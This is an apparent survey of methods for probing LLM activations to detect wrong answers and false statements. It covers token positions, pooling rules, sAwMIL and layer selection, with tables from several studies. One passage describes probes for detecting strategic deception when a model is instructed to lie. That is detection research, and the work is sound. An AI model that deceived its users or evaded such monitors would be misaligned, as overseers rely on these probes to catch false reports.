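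If a test set combines easy and hard datasets, a probe applied before the answer can also score well by recognising which dataset a question comes from. The main test set in Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, combines three datasets of equal size. Without passages, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answers 14% of the questions from one of them, MuSiQue, and 36% to 38% of those from the other two. A classifier that only recognised MuSiQue questions would have an AUROC of about 0.62. With passages, the gap in success rates widens and the same classifier would reach about 0.76. Results for each dataset separately are therefore more informative than a combined score.

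### When the reply is only the answer

Liu and colleagues compared their own detector with 23 existing ones, including versions of Orgad and colleagues' exact-answer probe and Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA classifier. They trained the detectors on the three combined datasets and also tested them on three others: PopQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. In their main results without passages, the exact-answer probe and SAPLMA both score 0.795 on the combined test set, and SAPLMA scores higher on the other three datasets (0.785 versus 0.749 on NQ, for example).

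Liu and colleagues report SAPLMA results from two different readouts, which explains the apparent conflict with the earlier finding. The version in their main comparison averages over several tokens, whereas Azaria and Mitchell read one. The second version reads only the last token, and without passages it stays within 0.014 of the exact-answer probe on every test set. The relevant comparison with Orgad and colleagues is between these two single-token probes, which nearly tie, and the main version leads because it averages.

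The tie is probably due to the prompt, which reads "Directly answer with the final answer without any explanation or reasoning process". A reply that follows this instruction contains only the answer, such as "Hartford", so the last generated token is the exact answer token or directly follows it. Liu and colleagues do not specify which token their version of the exact-answer probe reads, but the choice can hardly matter in such short replies. Their result therefore isn't evidence against using the exact answer token in long replies, where Orgad and colleagues found the advantage.

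This explanation is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 4, using passages from a real search system, the exact-answer probe scored 0.847, the averaging version of SAPLMA 0.806 and the last-token version 0.799. The exact-answer and last-token probes read nearly the same token, so the difference of about 0.05 between them must have some other cause. The original exact-answer method uses logistic regression and the original SAPLMA uses a small neural network, so part of any difference may come from the classifier rather than the position.

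### Removing the question or the answer

The detector that Liu and colleagues built, BEATRICE, approaches the question of position from the other direction. It starts with features from every token and then removes some. For each token, it takes four families of features from a single run of the model:

- the residual stream vector after layer 17, the best layer on validation data;
- five statistics of the model's next-token prediction, such as the probability of the token it generated and the gap between the two most likely tokens;
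- the size of each attention and MLP output, and how far each output raises the score of the generated token;
- how much attention flows between the passages, the question and the answer, and how concentrated it is.

Four families can be combined in 15 ways. For each combination, Liu and colleagues trained a small network that processes the passages, the question and the answer separately, then merges the results into a probability that the answer is correct. They selected three of these networks through a search on validation data, and a final small network combines the three outputs.

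To find out where the signal lies, they set all features from one part of the text to zero, retrained the detector, and measured the AUROC again:

| Passages in the prompt | Features removed | Combined test set | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| No | Question | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| No | Answer | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
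| Yes | None | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Yes | Passages | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| Yes | Question | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Yes | Answer | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.884 | 0.903 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is concentrated in the answer. In most columns, removing the answer lowers the score more than removing any other part, but the drop is usually only about 0.01 and never more than 0.032. For NQ and PopQA with passages, removing the question lowers the score slightly more than removing the answer.

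Liu and colleagues retrained the detector after each cut, so these small losses measure only what the remaining tokens can't replace. The answer tokens could still carry a lot of information. If the question and the answer carried exactly the same signal, removing either one would cause no loss. Orgad and colleagues measured how much a single token offers alone, so the two results can both hold. The exact answer token is usually the best single place to read, and a detector with access to the whole question can recover most of what that token provides.

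The detector still reaches 0.831 on the combined test set when it uses only the question's features and none from the passages or the answer. This is close to a pre-answer readout but not a pure one, because the attention features of a question token include how much the answer tokens later attend to it, which carries some information about the answer. The dataset effect also contributes to this score.

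### What the other signals add

Most of BEATRICE's performance comes from the residual stream. Without passages, a detector that uses only residual stream features scores 0.834 on the combined test set, against 0.839 for the full detector. The other feature families help more on unfamiliar data, raising the AUROC on NQ from 0.795 to 0.814. Detectors built on each of these families also correctly classify between a third and a half of the examples that the residual stream detector gets wrong.

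The attention features show how a signal can predict correctness without measuring it. Liu and colleagues replaced one family's features with their averages and examined which decisions changed. When the prompt contains passages, the attention features favour answers that occur word for word in a passage. This works well when the passages are reliable, and on the combined test set these features were right in 81% of the decisions they changed. For wrong answers that appear in a passage, they were right only 11% of the time, and never on NQ or TriviaQA. On NQ, 45% of the wrong answers appear in a passage.

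Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to predict correctness from the text of the question and answer alone, without Qwen's activations. On the combined test set without passages, it scored 0.831, almost as high as BEATRICE. On TriviaQA, which neither was trained on, it scored 0.765 and BEATRICE scored 0.874. A high score on data similar to its training data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything the text doesn't already reveal.

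### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

A probe at the exact answer token could rely on information that attention heads have brought over from the question, or on the answer itself. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, call the first kind of signal question-anchored and the second answer-anchored. They tried to separate the two in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions.

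In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the decisive tokens are the subject, "South Carolina", and the property, "capital". For a probe at layer k, they zeroed the attention from later tokens to these tokens in layers 1 to k, then ran the probe again. If the probe's prediction for the answer "Columbia" changed, they classed the example as question-anchored, and otherwise as answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities shifted a lot for question-anchored examples and hardly moved for answer-anchored ones. Blocking random question tokens had almost no effect.

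Part of the result follows from this definition, because it sorts examples by whether the intervention changed the verdict. The sorting also depends on the cut-off. A drop in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the verdict, but a larger drop from 0.95 to 0.60 does not. Better evidence comes from a measurement Luo and colleagues made before sorting the examples. They estimated how strongly the attention from question to answer influences the probe on each example, and the estimates formed two separate peaks, one near zero.

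Luo and colleagues ran two further experiments on the groups. In the first, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. For example, the question might now ask for the capital of France while the answer is still "Columbia". A probe that compares the answer with the question should now reject it. The probe's verdict changed much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones, and swapping in random tokens had a smaller effect. In the second experiment, they ran the model on the answer without the question. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples but barely for answer-anchored ones.

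An answer-anchored signal therefore can't come from checking the answer against the question, since the probe gives nearly the same output when there is no question. Some answers may simply look more reliable than others, for example because the name is common or the wording is specific. The text classifier of Liu and colleagues shows that such cues can predict correctness quite well on familiar data. Luo and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it suggests that part of their second pathway may be a regularity in the text that the probe has learned, rather than the model's estimate of truth.

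The split also corresponds to differences in the model's knowledge. The model answered question-anchored examples more accurately, and these involved more popular entities, while answer-anchored examples more often involved obscure ones. A probe may therefore be least able to check an answer when the model is most likely to be wrong.

Luo and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of signal from the activations in runs without any blocking. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. Using the predictions to combine two specialised correctness probes raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions from 0.70 to 0.75. Adjusting how strongly the answer attends to the question, based on the predicted type, raised it to 0.79. Both methods still require someone to find the exact tokens.

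### The end of the first sentence as a substitute

Finding the exact answer takes an additional model call for many replies. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose a position that can be found without one. The answer is often in the reply's first sentence, so a simple rule-based program finds the last token of that sentence for the probe to read. This token is usually a full stop shortly after the answer, where the model may have stored a summary of the claim.

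The method improved every detector that Wang and colleagues tested, including some that use only token probabilities or the text. The improvement was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the method made little difference. Llama often continued to the 30-token limit, repeating itself or moving on to another subject, and some of its replies ended mid-sentence on a token unrelated to the answer. Part of the gain therefore comes from avoiding an especially bad last token, and a longer limit or a better stopping rule might change how large the gain is.

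Wang and colleagues also measured how well the activations of correct and incorrect answers separate. The ratio of the variance between the two classes to the variance within them rose on all five question sets, including from 0.0013 to 0.0185 on TriviaQA. A second measure, which compares each example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other, improved on every set except HotpotQA.

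They compared the end of the first sentence only with the last generated token, so it is unclear how much of the exact answer token's advantage this shortcut recovers. They justify the shortcut partly by arguing that finding the exact answer requires having the correct answer in advance. That is true of the method Orgad and colleagues used for correct replies, but a language model can extract the short answer from a reply without being given the correct one.

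The rule can also select the wrong claim. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then wrote that both were American and that the answer was yes. A probe at the end of the first sentence reads the "No", while a user would probably take the conclusion as the answer. A researcher who truncates such replies has to make sure that the correctness label refers to the same claim as the activations. The method is even less suitable for models that reason at length before they answer, because their first sentence may not contain an answer.

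### Answers without a short core

Extraction works well on questions with short answers. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the exact answer tokens and found by manual checks that it was right for about 97% of the answers. Using GPT-4o this way is harder to justify outside an experiment, because a system that sends it every reply could also ask it whether the reply is correct. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller extractor for practical use.

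Failed extractions are another drawback. Both studies drop examples in which they can't locate the answer, so their scores cover only the remaining replies. A deployed detector also has to score replies like the dropped ones, such as one that mentions both Hartford and New Haven without making clear which is the answer.

A biography, summary or explanation poses a more basic problem, because it makes many claims, each with its own decisive words, and one wrong date can make the whole text incorrect. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work and suggest probing the most meaningful entities in a summary. Probing at the end of the first sentence doesn't solve the problem, since the error may come later.

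Wang and colleagues probed the last generated token, at a layer their method selected automatically, and got worse results on summaries than on question answering. The average AUROC fell from 0.73 on question answering to 0.61 on summaries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 0.85 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The tasks and labelling methods differ, so the token's position may not account for the whole drop. But a probe on the last token of a summary can detect an early error only if some trace of the error remains in the model's activations at that token.

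## Combining several tokens when the right one is unknown

A long reply about a town's history may contain a single wrong date, and nobody running the probe knows in advance where it is. Pooling combines activations or probe scores from several tokens into one score, so there is no need to find the right token first. But many of those tokens have nothing to do with whether the text is true, and a probe may still give them high scores.

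### Six pooling rules

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules for combining the scores of a text's n tokens into one score. Leaving out the constant b, the score of token t is s_t = θ · h_t, where θ is the probe's direction and h_t is the activation vector at that token.

The false statement "The Nile is in Peru." shows how much the rule matters. Suppose it has six tokens, and a truth probe gives them the following invented scores, where a positive score means "true":

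| The | Nile | is | in | Peru | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

| Rule | Score of the text | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_n | −0.6, false |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | −0.1, barely false |
| Maximum | the largest s_t | 1.1, true |
| Rolling mean | the largest mean of w neighbouring scores | 0.7, true (w = 2) |
| Softmax | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = e^(s_t/φ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/φ) | 0.5, true (φ = 1) |
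| Attention | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j) | −1.5, false |

The maximum uses only the score of 1.1 at "in", which is noise because the statement hasn't claimed anything at that point. The mean dilutes the probe's strong and correct signal at "Peru" to almost nothing.

Softmax pooling approaches the mean score when the temperature φ is very high, because all tokens get nearly equal weight, and the maximum score when φ is very low. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the example scores 0.08. Attention pooling uses a second learned vector, q, to weight the tokens. If q · h_t in the example is 3 at "Peru", 1 at the full stop and 0 elsewhere, "Peru" gets 75% of the weight.

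The three rules that fail here would succeed if the probe scored falsehood instead of truth. Every score would change sign, and the highest would be 2.0, at "Peru". A text with one wrong claim is false as a whole, so looking for the token that seems most false makes more sense than looking for the one that seems most true. Using the last token or the mean gives the same classification whether the probe scores truth or falsehood.

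### Pooling before or after the probe

A researcher can average the activations and apply the probe to the result, or apply the probe to every token and average the scores. For a linear probe, the two are identical:

θ · (h_1 + … + h_n)/n = (s_1 + … + s_n)/n

Averaging across tokens before a probe's nonlinear step gives a different result from averaging after it. If two tokens score 4 and −1, their mean score is 1.5, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of 0.82. Converting each score first gives 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. The order also matters for a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

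With the maximum, the order of scoring and pooling matters even for a linear probe. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and θ is (1, −1). The scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (3, 3), which is not the activation of either token and scores 0.

The choice of training tokens often matters more than the order of pooling and scoring. A direction learned from averaged activations can differ from one learned at the last token, even if the researcher later applies both to the same averages. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with its own pooling rule. If a researcher instead trains at the last token and then pools, the probe has to score kinds of token that were not in its training data.

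### The part of a statement that settles its truth

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad doubt that the signal always lasts until the final token, and they split each statement into two parts. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the words "The city of Riga is in" have no truth value yet, and "Latvia" determines whether the statement is true.

A probe that reads a whole text should not label it true or false at the opening words. A probe trained only at the last token has not been trained to hold back in this way. In one of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's examples, a question follows a false statement. A mass-mean probe on Llama-3-8B scored 0.39 at the full stop, which correctly counts as false, but 0.95 at the closing question mark, which counts as true. The probe also gave confident scores to tokens in a sentence that makes no factual claim.

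Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object that the usual probes use labels that describe the world, though the model may never have learned the fact in question, and that a probe with only two classes must classify such a statement as true or false. They therefore add a third class, "neither", made of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." A model can't have learned whether this is true, since neither place exists.

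### Training on every token with sAwMIL

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), which trains on all the tokens of a statement. Multiple-instance learning is for data in which only groups of items, called bags, have labels. Here each bag contains the activation vectors of one statement's tokens. For a probe that detects true statements, each true statement is a positive bag, and each false or "neither" statement is a negative one. At least one token in a positive bag should carry the signal, and no token in a negative bag should.

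Training has three stages, all built on the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes:

1. The first SVM tries to score every token in a negative bag at −1 or lower. In a positive bag it can't set a target for each token, because it is unclear which one carries the signal, so it sets one for the average. If one of n tokens scores +1 and the rest score −1, the average is (2 − n)/n, and the SVM tries to reach at least this value. For six tokens, it is −0.67.
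2. This SVM then scores every token in the positive bags. A token gets a positive label if its score is among the highest share η and it belongs to the part that settles the statement. With η = 0.2 and 6,000 tokens, the top 1,200 are candidates, but any that come from the opening words still get a negative label.
3. An ordinary SVM trains on all the individual tokens with their new labels, ignoring which statement each came from.

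The first stage can already lower the scores of many opening words. If "The city of Riga is in" begins both a true and a false statement in the training data, the causal mask makes its activations identical in both. Any classifier therefore gives them the same scores in both statements, and training on the negative bag lowers those scores.

Besides the model's activations, the second stage needs the position where the decisive part of each training statement begins. This is easy to find in statements built from a template, but in ordinary text someone would have to mark it. The finished probe doesn't need it for new statements.

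Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three such probes, one each for true, false and "neither", and combine their scores into three probabilities. They then use conformal prediction, which calibrates the output on separate data so that the set of labels it returns contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. If the set is empty or contains several labels, the combined probe abstains.

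### How sAwMIL compares with last-token probes

The study covers 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets: city locations, uses of medicines, and word definitions. It measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

Averaged over the models, sAwMIL scores 0.99 on cities, 0.87 on medicines and 0.89 on words when it reads only the last token. Its scores are almost the same when it reads all the tokens. A mass-mean probe trained at the last token scores 0.68 on cities when it reads that token, but 0.08 when it takes the highest output over all tokens. For half of the models, the score over all tokens is exactly 0 and does not vary between random resamples of the test data, which is what happens when a classifier puts every statement in the same class.

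The gap between 0.68 and 0.99 doesn't measure the effect of position, because the mass-mean probe trained on only two classes. It can recognise a "neither" statement only by abstaining, and it often gives such statements confident scores instead. An SVM that trains on all three classes, but only at the last token, is a fairer comparison. It performs about as well as sAwMIL when read at that token. Its performance drops when it scores every token, and sAwMIL then beats it in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset.

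Unlike the SVM, sAwMIL can abstain, which complicates even this comparison. When sAwMIL has to classify every statement, its averages are 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87, so abstention seems to account for some of its lead, especially on medicines.

Reading the same sAwMIL probe in two ways comes closest to testing position alone, and the result shows that the last token contains the signal. This doesn't refute the argument that a signal can fade before the end, because the decisive word in these statements comes at or very near the end. A suitable test would need sentences that continue after the decisive word, such as "Riga is in Latvia, as the old map on the wall of the station shows." The study does establish that a probe trained at one position can fail badly when applied to all positions.

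sAwMIL also transfers to new subjects, though not equally well from each dataset. Without abstention, a probe trained on cities averages 0.63 on the other two datasets, compared with 0.76 for medicines and 0.81 for words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the difference to the wider range of topics among the word definitions.

### Whether truth and falsehood are opposites

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood span more than one dimension. If truth and falsehood lay at opposite ends of one axis, the directions of the true probe and the false probe would have a cosine similarity of −1. The directions they found are less opposed than this, and those from sAwMIL are less opposed than those from the last-token SVM. The effective rank of the two directions, which would be 1 if both lay on a single line and can be at most 2, is 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL.

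The choice of training tokens may explain part of this result. Both sAwMIL probes learn to give low scores to the opening words, so their directions may share a component that encodes whether the claim is complete. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes truth and the second encodes completeness. The true probe could then point along (1, 1) and the false probe along (−1, 1), which are at right angles even though truth has only one axis. The second coordinate doesn't help a probe trained only on complete statements. The "neither" class can also increase the angle between the two directions, for the SVM as well as for sAwMIL.

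Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a steering experiment to test whether the directions influence what a model generates. They shifted the activation along a probe's direction at the last token before the decisive part, for example at "in". They then measured how much this changed the log probability of the correct continuation, and subtracted the change for random tokens of the same length. If switching from a negative to a positive shift adds 0.9 to the log probability of "Latvia" and 0.3 to that of the random tokens, the specific effect is 0.6.

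The normalised effect at the stronger dose was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.33 for the SVM and 0.16 for the mass-mean probe. TTPD, a method that separates the truth direction from a direction for polarity (whether the statement contains "not"), reached 0.41. TTPD also trains at the last token, so a probe trained there can still find a direction that the model uses.

### A result in favour of the last token

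Sadeghi and Becker (2026) directly compared the last token with pooling and reached the opposite recommendation. Their paper, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, is mainly about whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment it usually isn't, which is another reason not to judge a readout position by how well the probe's direction steers.

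For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers. The model read each question with one of its answers, and the probe classified the answer as true or false. They pooled only over the answer's tokens, so words from the question can't explain any drop in AUROC. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and pooled over the whole review. The table shows the AUROC at the last token and how much each kind of pooling changes it.

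| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with maximum pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

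After correction for multiple comparisons, the last token was significantly better in eight of the 12 cases and never significantly worse. For truthfulness alone, it was better in five of six cases, with mean pooling on Qwen the exception.

The losses from maximum pooling come from a probe trained at the last token, whose direction Sadeghi and Becker applied to every token of the answer. They point out that activations at earlier tokens have different averages and spread, so the direction may not suit them. This mismatch is the likely cause of both the drop and the failure of the last-token probes in the sAwMIL study. Sadeghi and Becker also tried maximum pooling with a direction computed from averaged activations, and it was never better than using the last token. They did not train a direction on the individual tokens of the whole answer, which is what sAwMIL does.

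Taking the maximum has a second weakness: a long answer can get a high score just because it contains more tokens. If the scores of irrelevant tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 10 averages 1.5, and the highest of 100 averages 2.5. Better training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Mean pooling probably causes losses on truthfulness because an answer may become true or false at a single word, and averaging mixes that word's vector with many others. Averaging caused no loss on sentiment, perhaps because sentiment runs through a whole review. Training at the wrong position can't explain the losses, because Sadeghi and Becker computed a new direction from the averaged activations. The losses on truthfulness are small, at most 0.016, so mean pooling is a reasonable fallback when the last token is likely to be unsuitable.

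### Labels for individual tokens

sAwMIL has to estimate which tokens carry the signal. If someone marks them in advance, a researcher can skip the first two stages and train an ordinary probe on the tokens directly. This requires a label for each claim or entity, the exact characters it covers, and a way to match those characters to tokens, since tokenizers split names differently.

The researcher also has to decide how to label the tokens outside the error. Those before a claim is complete should count as neutral. Those after an error are harder to label, because a later full stop may carry a summary of the false claim without being part of the error. If the full stop is labelled correct, the probe learns to ignore that summary, but if it is labelled false, the probe may flag the error several words too late.

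It takes less work to copy the label of the whole text to every token. In a balanced dataset, the opening words are then useless but not misleading, because identical activations are labelled true and false equally often and the probe can do no better than give them a neutral score. In an unbalanced dataset, the probe learns to recognise the subject. If most training statements about Riga are true, "Riga" gets a high score before any claim appears.

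In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used labels for individual tokens to find invented facts in long responses. They had a language model check entities such as names, dates and citations with web searches. The labels mark the tokens of the invented entities, and the probe scores each token of the response. A system can therefore flag one wrong name in a biography without rejecting the rest, even while the model is still generating text. Restricting the labels to entities keeps them manageable because an entity has clear boundaries, unlike an error in how a response connects two correct facts.

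### Lies that run through a whole response

The signal of a lie can appear earlier in a response than the signal of an invented fact. If the prompt instructs a model to deceive, the instruction comes before the response, so the causal mask allows every response token to reflect it. The word "The" at the start of a lie can have different activations from "The" at the start of an honest answer, before either contains a claim. Giving every token the same label is therefore much easier to justify for instructed lies than for factual errors.

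In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use probes to score each token of a model's response, then average those scores to score the whole response. Averaging suits a model that is deceptive throughout its response, but it works less well for a report with one false sentence, because each token affects the average less as the report gets longer. A token that scores 3 adds 0.3 to the average of 10 tokens but only 0.01 to the average of 300.

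McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token can do poorly when the signal is spread out. Their probes detect whether a conversation involves high stakes, such as a medical emergency, rather than whether it is true. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, while the last token consistently did poorly. They explain that the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation.

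The maximum and the rolling mean did nearly as well as the best rules on one dataset of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words reveal the stakes there. Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax did slightly better on the test data. Both needed a minimum amount of training data to perform best, and the mean was strongest on small training sets.

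### Matching the rule to the text

For a short statement with the decisive word near the end, the last token is the best starting point. Averaging across tokens dilutes the signal, and taking the maximum adds noise from tokens that appear before the statement can be judged true or false. If a question or remark follows the statement, the last token of the statement is a safer choice than the last token of the text. If the exact answer token in a reply can be located, probing that token makes pooling unnecessary.

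Taking the mean of the token scores is sensible when the property applies to the whole text, as with instructed deception, or when there are few labelled examples. For a long report with an occasional error, it is better to keep each token's score, or to take the maximum score from a probe that scores falsehood. Either way, the training data should include many ordinary tokens labelled negative. The cut-off should come from texts about as long as those the system will process, because the maximum tends to rise with length.

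A rolling mean is useful when an error covers several neighbouring tokens, such as a long name or an invented quotation. It smooths out single noisy tokens, but the window has to match the length of the error. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, which would dilute a wrong date almost as much as a mean over all tokens does. A six-token statement is also too short to fill that window.

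Given enough training data, attention pooling can learn which tokens to weight most when the decisive position varies between texts. It can also learn a shortcut, such as giving most of the weight to names that happened to appear in false training examples. Comparing the weights with where a person would mark the error is a quick way to check for this.

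## Choosing the layer

After choosing a token, a researcher has to choose the layer at which to read it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple statements about cities separate true from false almost perfectly at both layer 7 and layer 25. On statements that contain "not", the layer 25 probe still works, but the layer 7 probe ranks false statements above true ones. A high score on statements like those in the training data is therefore not enough to choose between layers.

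### Four ways to pick a layer

Activation patching can be used to choose a layer by its effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B this way. This method finds where the model uses a vector, which may not be where a probe reads it best.

The variance ratio measures how far apart true and false statements lie at layer l, relative to the spread within each class:

R(l) = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

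Here μ_true and μ_false are the mean activations of the two classes, and μ is the overall mean. The distances and variances are averages over all coordinates. The researcher picks the layer with the highest ratio. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, chose layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct this way, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the same criterion.

The ratio is quick to compute because it requires no probe, but it averages over all coordinates, while a probe can rely on a single direction. Suppose true statements average +3 and false ones −3 in one coordinate, the other 4,095 coordinates carry no signal, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The ratio in the useful coordinate is (9 + 9) / (1 + 1) = 9, but over all 4,096 it drops to about 0.002. A probe on the useful coordinate would still classify more than 99% of the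 statements correctly. Measurements by Wang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also show that the ratio is only loosely related to the probe's performance. The ratio was higher on HotpotQA than on the question set SQuAD (0.0075 versus 0.0049), but the probe did worse on HotpotQA (an AUROC of 0.83 versus 0.89).

A validation sweep trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. This comes closest to measuring what the researcher wants, but it requires labels. The sweep takes little compute once the activations are on disk. Wang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

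### The first peak of intrinsic dimension

Wang and colleagues also propose a criterion that needs no labels, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID). The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe how they vary. Points on a curved line in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because distance along the line is enough to locate each point.

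To estimate it, the researcher takes each reply's vector at a given layer, finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and computes m = r₂ / r₁. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the density of this ratio is

f(m) = d · m^(−(d + 1)), for m ≥ 1

Half of the ratios then exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 when d is 1 but only 1.07 when d is 10. In a high-dimensional set, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

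Repeating the estimate at every layer gives a curve. Wang and colleagues found that the curve usually has one peak in the middle of the network and can have another, often higher, near the output. They hypothesise that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, which matters for correctness, and that the late one reflects information about individual words, which returns as the model prepares its next token. FEPoID therefore selects the earliest peak, but it discards a peak if the dimension rises steadily over the following layers, up to a set horizon, and ends above the peak.

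Suppose the dimensions at layers 1 to 10 are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 14, 12, 11, 15 and 13, and the horizon is three layers. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values rise from 9 to 13, so the rule discards it. Layer 6 is the next peak. The values after it are 12, 11 and 15, which do not rise steadily, so the rule selects layer 6 even though layer 9 has the highest dimension.

The table compares three criteria for choosing a layer by the average AUROC of probes at the layers they select. The probes predict either whether an answer is correct, using the last generated token, or whether a summary is correct.

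| Model | Task | FEPoID | Lowest validation loss | Highest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Questions | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.684 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Questions | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Questions | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Questions | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.648 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.600 |
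| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 | 0.734 |

Taking the first peak clearly beats taking the highest one. On questions, FEPoID and the sweep nearly tie on average, but the sweep leads on TriviaQA, by 0.786 to 0.752 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FEPoID has a real advantage on summaries, especially with Mistral. It also runs in about 10 seconds, against 30 for the sweep, but this matters little when the probe needs labelled training data anyway. The sweep here selects the layer by loss, which penalises overconfident probabilities, and a sweep that selected by AUROC might do better.

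FEPoID doesn't use the labels, so it picks the same layer whether the probe is meant to detect wrong answers or politeness. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on replies and summaries. In a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B, the layer it selected also worked well for sorting texts by topic and for spotting sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb. None of these tests involved judging whether a supplied statement is true, so it is unclear whether FEPoID finds a layer where a probe for statement truth also works on negations or arithmetic.

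### Nine tasks at every layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer instead of selecting one. They used nine tasks that require an increasing number of steps to judge:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example (some reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
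| F2 | Combine two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Check two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Count two countries among six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
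| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

Each dataset has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The wrong results in the arithmetic tasks are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate often isn't enough to spot them. The four models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 26 to 42 layers. The probes are linear and read the residual stream at the full stop of each statement. The statements are given without an instruction to judge them, since that would shift the directions.

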